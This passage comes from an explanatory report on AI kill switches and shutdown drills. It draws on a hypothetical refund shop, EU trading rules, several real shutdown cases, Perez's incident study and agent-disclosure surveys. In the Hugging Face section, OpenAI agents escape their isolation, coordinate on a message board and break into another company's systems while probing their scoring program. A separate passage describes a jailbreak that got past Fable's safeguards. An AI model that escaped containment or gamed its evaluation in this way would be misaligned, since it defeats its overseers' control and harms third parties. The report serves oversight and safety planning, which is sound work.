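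Repeating an identical drill adds little. If the shop holds all 59 drills on Tuesday afternoons, with the same fault and the same experienced employee, the results support 95% reliability only under those conditions. If half of all emergencies happen at night or at weekends, when the switch never works because nobody answers the phone, overall reliability could be as low as 48% even if every drill succeeded. Staff also learn to recognise the drill, so they get faster at it without getting better at handling an unfamiliar fault.

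The organiser should instead list possible conditions (times of day, faults, people on duty, missing tools) and draw from the list at random, giving more weight to those more likely in a real emergency. The bound then applies to the list as a whole, but not to conditions left off it. Repeating an identical drill is useful mainly for checking a repair after a failure.

### Rules and practice in other fields

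Financial regulators already require some of these tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at trading venues. Each firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. The shop needs the same information about its refunds to stop one agent without stopping the others.

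The regulation sets out several kinds of test:

- Every year, the firm must assess its algorithms, its approval process and its arrangements for keeping the business running. The risk-management staff write a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies.
- As part of that assessment, the firm must stress-test its trading systems and controls, including the kill functionality. It uses twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests must not affect live trading.
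- The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and must have another way to manage the orders and positions left behind. It reviews and tests its continuity arrangements, which include these, once a year.
- It must periodically test how staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

The stress test would suit the shop well because it could show whether heavy traffic would use up the payment provider's request limit and block the shop's cancellations. If its busiest day in the past six months brought 18,000 conversations, the shop would try the kill switch in the copy with 36,000.

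The regulation also requires alerts to appear within five seconds of the relevant event, whereas the shop's monitor took 40 minutes on the Saturday of the double refunds. Trading firms can detect many problems from prices and volumes alone, while somebody may have to read the conversation to recognise a wrongful refund. But a monitor could spot two payments for one order just as quickly. The regulation requires cancellation to be immediate but gives no limit in seconds, and it doesn't require unannounced drills.

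A legal duty to test doesn't guarantee that firms test well. Firms assess themselves, and the regulation doesn't make them publish the results. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued guidance to national supervisors in February because their practices had diverged in several areas, including testing. According to the law firm Linklaters, the guidance warns that a series of small changes can add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested. The shop's agent could drift in the same way after twenty minor edits to its instructions, since each might seem too small to justify a new drill. The shop should therefore also set a maximum number of edits between drills.

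Closing an emergency shutdown valve completely would halt a process plant, so operators often move it only part of the way and back, which lets them test it more frequently without stopping production. This partial test shows whether the valve is stuck, but not whether it would close fully and stop the flow. Operators still need a full test for that, usually during planned maintenance.

The shop's component tests are partial tests too. Assume again that the kill switch develops one hidden failure every ten years. Suppose that monthly component tests find 70% of such failures and a yearly live drill finds the rest. Each part contributes its rate of failure multiplied by half its test interval:

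0.7 × 0.1 × (1/12) / 2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 / 2 ≈ 0.3% + 1.5% = 1.8%

With the yearly drill alone, the chance of failure on demand would be 5%. The small tests remove almost two thirds of the risk, and most of what remains comes from faults they can't find. The 70% is a guess, and the shop could improve it by recording which kind of test found each fault.

Some companies deliberately break parts of their cloud services to test whether the rest keeps working, a practice called fault injection. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, switches off live servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A company could test its kill switch the same way. If the switch is designed to fail closed, the company would disconnect the control service and count the requests that the model still answers. That count should be zero once any stored permissions have expired.

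As of November 2026, no AI company appears to have published results from a shutdown drill. The closest published equivalent is a test OpenAI ran before restoring access to its model for long tasks. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitor that could pause the session and alert the user. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Like OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face break-in, this test used familiar cases and didn't measure how quickly staff would respond.

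California may eventually require more. According to Financial Express, Governor Newsom's September order on kill switches says that their effectiveness should be independently and continually verified.

### Whether live drills endanger users

The main objection to live drills is that they can hurt the people the kill switch is meant to protect. The outage Cloudflare caused with its own kill switch supports this. The customers in a drill also have not agreed to take part.

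The danger depends on how the company designs the drill. The Tuesday drill affects about 20 customers an hour, sends them to waiting staff, and plants a fault that can't reach their accounts. The shop can also estimate whether the benefit justifies the disruption. Stopping the whole agent unnecessarily costs about $3,000, so stopping it for 5% of customers costs about $150. The table assumes monthly component tests, one emergency a year and a loss of $16,200 if the switch fails.

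| Live drills a year | Expected loss from failed stops | Cost of the drills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $290 | $150 | $440 |
| Two | $170 | $300 | $470 |
| Twelve | $70 | $1,800 | $1,870 |

On these figures, the shop should hold one or two live drills a year and do the rest of its practice in the copy. More live drills would make sense if a failed stop cost much more than $16,200, or if staff changed often.

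However carefully a company plans its tests, it should run them in the copy the first time it uses a new switch, or an old switch on a new kind of task, because nobody yet knows what the switch will break. It should also use the copy for stress tests at twice the normal peak, in line with the trading rules, and whenever it can't confine the planted fault to test accounts or nobody is available to take over the work.

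Rehearsing in a copy of the system is most justified when shutting down the real product could injure someone. A hospital shouldn't switch off its warnings about dangerous drug combinations to see how quickly staff notice. It can rehearse the full shutdown in a copy with invented patients, and test live only the parts that don't affect care, such as whether the on-call pharmacist answers the phone at 3 a.m.

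## What real shutdowns have shown

Some shutdowns, such as withdrawing a product from every customer in one evening, are too disruptive to rehearse, so people have learned about them from real events. The questions are the same for each of the five cases below: who noticed the problem, who decided to stop, what stopped and how fast, what kept running, what losses the shutdown caused and how service resumed.

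### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on June 9, 2026. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody objected.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it during a call about something else to White House officials, who sent him to the Treasury Secretary.

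It isn't certain that this led to the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

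The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy relays a White House official's description of the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours". The sides also dispute whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could be reached. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official claims the company said he was at a wellness retreat, while a source close to Anthropic denies this and says its executives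 were in touch within 15 minutes. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and the account of the 90-minute deadline comes mainly from Anthropic's side.

The later times are easier to check because several companies posted notices. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived. The outage trackers IsDown and Pingoru kept copies of the notices that followed, in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) respectively.

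| Eastern time, June 12 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | The government sets a 90-minute deadline, according to Anthropic's side |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service says Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |

The shutdown took about three and a half hours measured to Anthropic's announcement, and more than four and a half measured to when users lost access. Neither figure shows how fast Anthropic's kill switch works, because the company may have spent part of that time arguing with officials or working out how to comply.

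The order covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it stopped both models for everyone. A company can't build that kind of check in an evening. If a court told the refund shop to stop its agent for customers in one country, the shop could limit the shutdown to those customers only if it already recorded where each customer lived.

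Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers who had already tested an older one could switch to it. Netlify, which hosts websites and passes requests on to AI models, took more than six hours after the shutdown to post a notice that Fable requests were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). It marked the incident as resolved on June 15, when Fable was still unavailable, so a status page can be a poor record of when service returned.

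Whether the shutdown was a false trip depends on how dangerous Amazon's finding was. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, which they argued had taken the best models away from defenders.

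A person familiar with the government's thinking gave a different reason for the order, saying that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the fault or paused access. That complaint about the company's response to a warning could be fair even if the fault was minor. The suspicion about Chinese access would be a separate reason to act. But the government has published no technical finding, so most of the evidence about the danger comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose.

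The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, but it covered foreign nationals from every country. It also treated access to the model as an export. Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The government could argue that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, but the article finds that argument weak because the rules don't treat potential access alone as an export.

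Legion, which makes software for lawyers, is the only customer known to have sued over the order. It sued the US government on June 23. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, as Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. It dropped the case after the government lifted the order, according to Sawicki (2026) in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, so no court settled the question.

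Nobody has published a total cost of the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, but not all of them used Fable. Customers who lost money probably had to absorb the losses themselves. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits and which exclude liability for the consequences.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 Commerce allowed Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, while the limits on Fable stayed in place. Under the letter, Commerce could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on July 1, after more than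 18 days. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which makes the product less convenient. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier will block the next one. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were a weak reason for withdrawing the model.

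Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would shorten a dispute like this one, provided the developer isn't the only one scoring.

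### Grok's image editing

Anthropic stopped more than the order required. xAI had the opposite problem in January 2026 with Grok, its chatbot, which also runs inside the social network X. Since late December, users had been asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in revealing clothes. The people pictured, other users and journalists raised the alarm, and regulators in several countries demanded action.

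On January 9, about two weeks after the surge began, xAI limited image generation and editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Most people on X lost the tool, including those making harmless pictures, but anyone who paid could still use it. Grok's separate app and website still offered image editing without a subscription, so people who had lost the tool on X could make an image there and then post it on X.

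X announced a broader restriction on January 14. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers, and X would block such images where they were illegal. Within days, *Guardian* reporters found that the standalone version of Grok could still produce sexualised pictures of real people and that they could post the results on X. The function had therefore remained available through another route after both restrictions.

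Indonesia and Malaysia went much further and blocked Grok altogether, which also cut off people who used it for translation or homework. They restored access within weeks, after the company promised more safeguards.

xAI had restricted one way of reaching the function and not the function itself. A refund agent could have the same gap. If the shop disabled refunds in its website chat but forgot that the same agent also answered emails, fraudsters would only have to change channel. Revoking the payment credential would cover both. An image editor has no payment system to refuse the request, so the check has to run wherever the model produces an image.

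### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic signals, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and stayed where they were. Stopping when unsure is not always a safe state for a driverless car, because a car stopped in a junction blocks other traffic, including fire engines and ambulances.

Waymo published its explanation three days later. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it should go. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, the queue grew, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

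A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose remote employees can answer 100 requests a minute, and a power cut raises requests from 10 to 150 a minute. The queue then grows by 50 cars a minute. After half an hour, 1,500 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Remote help works well when cars need it one at a time but fails when the same event makes them all need it at once. Engineers worry about the same kind of shared fault in pairs of emergency stops. Adding more cars with the same design makes the problem worse.

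Waymo then suspended rides, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This resembles a category 1 stop. Shutting the cars down at once would have left more of them in the road. Rides resumed the next day, and Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively.

Waymo's remedy was therefore to make its cars stop less in that situation. The right choice for the refund agent may also depend on how many customers are affected. Passing one doubtful refund to a person is safe, but passing on 5,000 in the same morning could make customers wait weeks for their money. The shop therefore needs a plan for the queue as well as for the agent.

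### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face had to stop an attack without knowing who was behind it, whereas in the other cases the company running the system could see what it had to stop. The attack came from OpenAI's agents, which were not part of any product. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards in an internal test of hacking ability.

According to Perez's summary of the investigations that followed, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and set up their own message board. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program scoring their work.

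The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, 2026. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped it, and the company disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. So for about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI, the only organisation that could shut the agents down, didn't know that it needed to.

Hugging Face could block access to its own systems, but it could not stop the agents, which ran on OpenAI's computers and might have turned to another target. It also had nobody to contact. Record-keeping like that in the European trading rules would not have been enough, because the agents had got out without permission and were unlikely to label their traffic. OpenAI needed to detect the escape internally, as its newer monitoring system did when the recorded activity was replayed.

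No one has published a total for what the intrusion cost Hugging Face. The effects on OpenAI included the two-week training pause, and its research resumed in stages.

The refund shop is more likely to be in Hugging Face's position than in OpenAI's. Another company's agent might flood it with false claims, and the shop could only block the traffic and try to find the agent's owner. The shop should therefore be able to refuse automated requests without turning away human customers. It should also publish a contact who can be reached at night in case its own agent causes trouble elsewhere.

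### Knight Capital

The best-documented case is a 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a large US stock-trading firm, whose automated system did not use AI in the modern sense. On August 1, the system sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an abandoned function. The setting worked as intended on seven servers, but on the eighth it activated the old function, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete.

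Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. A monitor that detects a problem in time can still be useless if its message doesn't reach someone who knows what to do.

When trading began, Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. They wrongly suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. After this rollback, those servers began running the old function too, and the losses grew faster. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback had a similar but milder problem, because the version it restored was also sycophantic.

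Knight had no procedures to guide staff through an incident of this size. It would have lost a morning's business by stopping all orders at once, but doing so would have worked whichever server was at fault. The person on duty at the shop on Saturday evening should likewise cut off the refund tool before anyone tries to repair it.

Knight kept losing money after the orders stopped because it held billions of dollars' worth of stock positions it had never meant to take and had to close them at a loss. The "kill functionality" that EU rules now require would not have removed those positions, because it cancels only orders that have not yet gone through. Knight survived the week only because investors put in $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

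### The cases side by side

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Grok | Waymo | Hugging Face | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Amazon's researchers | Victims, users and journalists | Waymo's remote staff and other road users | Hugging Face | An internal system, in emails nobody acted on |
| Who decided | The US government, then Anthropic | xAI, and two governments | The cars' software, then Waymo | Hugging Face, later OpenAI | Knight |
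| What stopped | Two models, for everyone | Some image functions on X | Some cars, then all rides | The intrusion | Automated orders |
| How long it took | Over four and a half hours from the written order | About two weeks to the first restriction | Cars stopped at once, rides the same day | About two days, and another week to find the source | About 45 minutes |
| What kept running | Anthropic's other models | Image editing in the separate app and website | Queues of requests and blocked traffic | OpenAI's systems, out of Hugging Face's reach | Losses on unwanted shares |
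| Known cost | No published total | Free users lost the tool on X | Congestion, and no rides until the next day | No published total | Over $460 million, from the fault and not the stop |
| How service resumed | In stages, with a new classifier | Two countries lifted their blocks after promises | The next day, with software changes to follow | OpenAI's research resumed in stages | Trading continued after a rescue by investors |

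The times in the table can't be compared directly because they are measured from different events. Anthropic's time starts with a written order, and Knight's starts with the first bad trade. Measured from Fable's release, the Anthropic shutdown took more than three days.

The companies' monitoring did little to trigger these shutdowns. Outsiders raised the alarm in three of the cases, and Knight did not act on its internal warning. The shop should treat a call from its bank, or from a stranger who has found a fault, as seriously as an alert from its own monitor. Amazon's warning about Fable reached Anthropic and the government by different routes, and they still dispute whether Anthropic took it seriously enough.

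### What case reports can and can't prove

A single case can disprove a general rule. The San Francisco power cut showed that stopping isn't always safe, and Knight showed that a rollback can make things worse. A detailed report also gives the order of events, which a statistic leaves out. A firm that knew only that Knight lost $460 million would not have learned that all eight servers needed checking.

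Case reports can't show how common such failures are, because shutdowns that go smoothly rarely make the news. Suppose companies carry out 1,000 emergency stops in a year and ten fail. If the press covers eight of the failures and two of the successes, 80% of the published cases are failures, although the true rate is 1%. Published cases can also understate failures, since a company may hide a failed stop that harmed nobody outside it. The careful accounts that Cloudflare and Google published of their 2025 outages don't mean that their switches fail more often than those of companies that publish nothing.

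The reports also differ in quality. A regulator with access to Knight's records wrote the account of that failure a year later. The account of the Fable shutdown comes largely from two parties in a dispute, and the explanation of what Waymo's cars did comes from Waymo. Early accounts can be wrong. The first account of the Hugging Face intrusion described a single AI system straying from its task. A month later, investigators replaced it with an account of hundreds of agents working together.

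A shutdown also can't show what would have happened without it. If nobody misused Fable before June 12, that may be because the danger was small or because the model was available for only three days. What would have happened matters for judging whether the government was right, but more detail about the shutdown wouldn't reveal it.

The sequences are useful for planning drills even without knowing how often they occur. The shop could recreate Knight's mistake in the copy of its systems by planting a fault that gets worse when staff restore the earlier version. The organiser would then see whether the person on duty cuts off the payments before looking for the cause.

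## What surveys and incident records show

Perez, whose survey of AI laws found few duties to stop a system, also studied 1,400 AI incidents to see what, if anything, had stopped the system involved. In about 80% of the incidents he kept in the analysis, nothing had. The study did not measure how often kill switches fail.

### How Perez coded the incidents

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Each entry is an alleged harm or near harm that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez used the May 2026 version, which had 1,480 entries going back to 2003. He developed his questions on 80 of them and studied the other 1,400.

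He fixed the questions before the coding began: whether the AI system was central to the harm, what stopped it (if anything did), whether a stop could have worked, and, if no usable stop existed, whether the technology or the authority to use it was missing. Applying the first question removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answered the questions for every incident without seeing each other's answers. They agreed in 91% of cases on whether AI was central, in 80% on what had stopped it and in 60% on whether a stop had been possible.

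Two coders who both answer "nothing stopped it" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies a chance agreement of about 63%:

(0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.46

The models therefore achieved slightly less than half of the possible improvement over chance. Kappa was only 0.32 on whether a stop had been possible. Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when most answers fall into one category, as they do here. Even so, his count of stops is more reliable than his findings about what could have stopped the rest.

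Perez settled the two models' disagreements about agents and physical harm himself. For the others he used six fixed rules, and where no rule applied he chose the answer that weakened his argument. For example, if only one model coded a stop, he counted a stop. Choosing the opposite answer in the contested cases would raise the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to 86%. In the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share was 83%.

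He registered this procedure publicly before applying it to all the incidents, so he probably didn't choose the rules to suit the totals. But by then both models had finished coding, and he had reviewed their disagreements in 200 incidents. Registering it before the models started would have been a stronger safeguard.

Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models' answers had matched, chosen because they were hard, and changed five. The models also had only the database's summary and up to eight reports per incident to work from. If those didn't mention that an operator had cut the system off, neither the models nor a human coder using the same material could have detected it.

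### What stopped the systems

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. In the other 241, Perez found five kinds of stop.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as the developer, withdrew or suspended it | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 | 24% |
| A court ordered it | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 14% |
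| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro. Perez concludes that institutions stop harmful AI far more often than built-in switches do. That is true of the incidents in the database, but a built-in cutoff that works within seconds may prevent any reportable harm, so the 13% figure is probably too low.

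The count also depends on what qualifies as a stop. Perez's rules exclude withdrawing a system after the harm is complete, so he recorded no stop when a shopping centre took its security robots out of service days after one ran into a small child. Yet he counted Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The two cases look alike, and a stricter or looser reading of the rule would change the totals.

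### What was missing

Perez judged that 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents had a usable stop that nobody used, and that the other 632 had none. He found no incident in which stopping would have been impossible even in principle.

In 506 of those 632 incidents (80%), he classified the missing element as legal or institutional, meaning that the technology to stop the system was available but nobody had the authority to require its use. His example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts kept using it for years after researchers documented its errors and racial disparities, because no institution had the job of reviewing and withdrawing it.

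This result depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to classify deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. He acknowledges that someone who gave more weight to the difficulty of screening such content in advance would call many of these gaps technical. Reversing the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement would lower the legal share to 68%. Both models also cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases, and counting all of those as technical gaps would lower the legal share to 41%.

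The October 2026 revision of the study kept the totals but narrowed the conclusion. Perez had written that the means to stop usually existed but the authority to use them was usually missing. He now limits this claim to informational, economic and societal harms, because a new breakdown shows the reverse for physical harms and for agents.

| Incidents with no usable stop | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing technology |
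|---|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 | 20% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 80% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 86% |
| Agents that caused physical harm | 2 | 22 | 92% |

Perez had not planned this breakdown when he registered the study, and he presents it as exploratory. The differences are large but come from few incidents.

Incidents involving agents also ended in a stop more often, 32% of the time compared with 18% for tools that don't act on their own. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. He also warns that the models were least reliable at judging how autonomous a system was.

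In 82 of the 120 incidents Perez lists involving agents, the agent was not stopped. In 35 of those there was no usable way to stop it, which leaves 47 in which, by his coding, somebody could have stopped it and didn't. Those 47 support running drills, which show whether people will use a switch they already have. They are weak support for drills at the refund shop, though, because Perez counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agents, and 81 of the 120 incidents involved physical harm.

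### Why 80% is not the failure rate of kill switches

Of Perez's 972 unstopped incidents, 632 had no usable switch, and in the other 340 nobody used the one that existed. Most were therefore not failures on demand. However, Perez has no category for a failed attempt to stop an incident. In 2025, for example, Grok kept inserting the same political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it, and Perez recorded this as an incident with no stop and no usable means of stopping.

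Many entries also involve no product operator who could have acted. For example, if someone makes a fake video with software on their own computer and posts it, the software's developer has nothing to switch off. The entries also vary greatly in scale, from a single event to an Australian government system that issued hundreds of thousands of false debt notices.

The database also leaves out most faults that somebody stopped in time. Let *k* be how many times likelier an unstopped fault is to enter the database than a stopped one. Then:

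unstopped-to-stopped ratio in the database = true ratio × *k*

A share of 80% means four unstopped faults for every stopped one. If *k* is 10, the true ratio is 0.4 to one, so 29% of faults went unstopped. If *k* is 100, only 4% did. Nobody knows *k*, and although the database includes near harms, which would help in estimating it, they aren't labeled consistently. The database also misses harms that nobody noticed or stopped, such as a hiring tool rejecting good applicants. The true share could therefore be above or below 80%.

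### What developers disclose about thirty agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at which of 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, have a documented way to stop them. They collected 45 pieces of information on each agent from public sources and developers' replies, but did not test the agents' behaviour.

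They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30. They found none for four that can work autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The other six fall into neither group. Some business platforms with a documented stop only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the refund shop used such a platform, stopping the refund agent would also stop the one that orders stock.

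Developers disclose less about safety tests than about stopping. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. HubSpot reports that a security company tested Breeze's defences, but doesn't say how it did so or what it found, so a buyer can't tell whether the test covered stopping the agent.

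The survey covers information up to December 31, 2025, so it misses the kill switches that several companies developed after the incidents of 2026. The AI Agent Index website still showed the 2025 edition in June 2026, and there appears to be no later edition.

### What model suppliers document

The shop also depends on the controls its model supplier offers. Ansari compared in detail the May 2026 documentation for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. All three document rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use a model in a given time. Two of the three offer a way to suspend or revoke a running deployment. Ansari treats suspension and termination as one kind of control, so the comparison doesn't show which suppliers offer both.

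The supplier's rate limit would be a poor way to slow the agent's wrongful refunds. It applies to all the agent's conversations, about seven a minute at full release, so a limit low enough to slow those refunds would also delay customers asking about deliveries. The shop's own limit on the payment tool would slow only the refunds.

Ansari's ratings cover only whether the technology exists, so a supplier's off switch could qualify even if it took an hour to act or let requests in progress finish. Ansari separately used expert judgement, not tests, to rate each control against twelve combinations of an adversary's role and skill. The off switch was rated adequate against two, partly adequate against five and inadequate against two, and the other three did not apply.

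### Absent or undisclosed

Staufer and colleagues write "None" when they have confirmed that a control is absent and "None found" when they could find no public information. The difference matters most for safety, where 135 of 240 entries had no information. Public documents can't show whether a developer is withholding evidence of its safety practices or has none, though the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as withholding it. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four agents.

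A range can account for missing information. If every documented stop exists, at least 20 of the 30 agents (67%) have one. If the other ten also have stops that Staufer and colleagues didn't find, the figure is 100%. Treating every gap as an absence would present the lowest possible figure as the true one.

An undisclosed control can be nearly as bad for the shop as an absent one, because the person on duty can't use a stop they don't know about. But if a control exists, the shop can ask the supplier for instructions instead of having to build its own.

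Documentation doesn't prove that a control works, either. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examines the controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out agents in software for building them. The controls' names and documentation imply that an agent can take no further restricted action once one is in force. Khan describes an "enforcement gap" between what this implies and what the software does. A survey of documentation would still count these controls as present.

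### The missing counts

To calculate how often kill switches fail, companies would have to record every use, including those that worked and harmed nobody. Suppose 500 similar products report these figures for one year:

| Event | Count |
|---|---|
| Attempts to stop a product | 1,000 |
| Attempts that failed, all during real faults | 30 |
| Stops when there was no fault | 150 |
| Harmful faults that nobody tried to stop | 250 |

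Failure on demand: 30 / 1,000 = 3%

False trips per product per year: 150 / 500 = 0.3

Real faults that went unstopped: (30 + 250) / (850 + 250) ≈ 25%

The 850 in the last line is the number of attempts made during real faults. In this example the switches work 97% of the time, but a quarter of harmful faults are not stopped, mostly because nobody tried to stop them. Better switches would barely reduce that share, but better monitoring might. A record of public incidents would contain mainly the 280 unstopped faults and few of the 820 that staff stopped.

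The companies would first have to agree on definitions. A stop should count as a failure if it took effect after its deadline or left some of the activity running. Drills should be reported separately from emergencies, because staff may be better prepared for a drill. Different kinds of product should also be reported separately, since a figure that combined chatbots with driverless cars would describe neither. The 250 faults that nobody tried to stop would be the hardest to count, because companies would have to find them in later reviews and complaints.

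Existing reporting laws won't produce these figures. California, New York and the EU have set up systems for reporting serious AI incidents to the authorities, but Perez finds that none provides for a public register. Because these systems collect reports of incidents, they would also usually miss a stop that prevented any harm from occurring.

The shop could start by recording in its own log, after each stop, whether the stop worked and whether there was a real fault. But at about one emergency a year, a useful rate would take decades, so the shop would need to pool its figures with other companies. An industry body could collect the figures without publishing names, since a company that expects bad publicity from a failed stop has a reason not to report it.

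## Showing outsiders that the controls work

Suppose another retailer wants to use the refund agent and asks for proof that the shop can stop it. A safety case organizes the shop's logs, drill results and diagrams so that an outsider can find the weakest part of the evidence and ask about it. If the shop handed over only the documents, the retailer would not know which pages mattered or what was missing.

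### Building a safety case

A safety case has four parts. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. The argument breaks the claim into smaller steps and explains why together they establish it. The evidence is the records that support each step. The stated doubts, which engineers call defeaters, are reasons a step might be wrong even if its evidence is accurate. A safety case that lists none is probably unfinished.

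The shop claims that within two minutes of a stop order, the refund agent can send no more money and the state of every payment is known, meaning that the shop's records and the bank's agree on whether the money has moved. This is better than the broader claim that "the agent is safe to stop," because nobody could say what result would disprove that.

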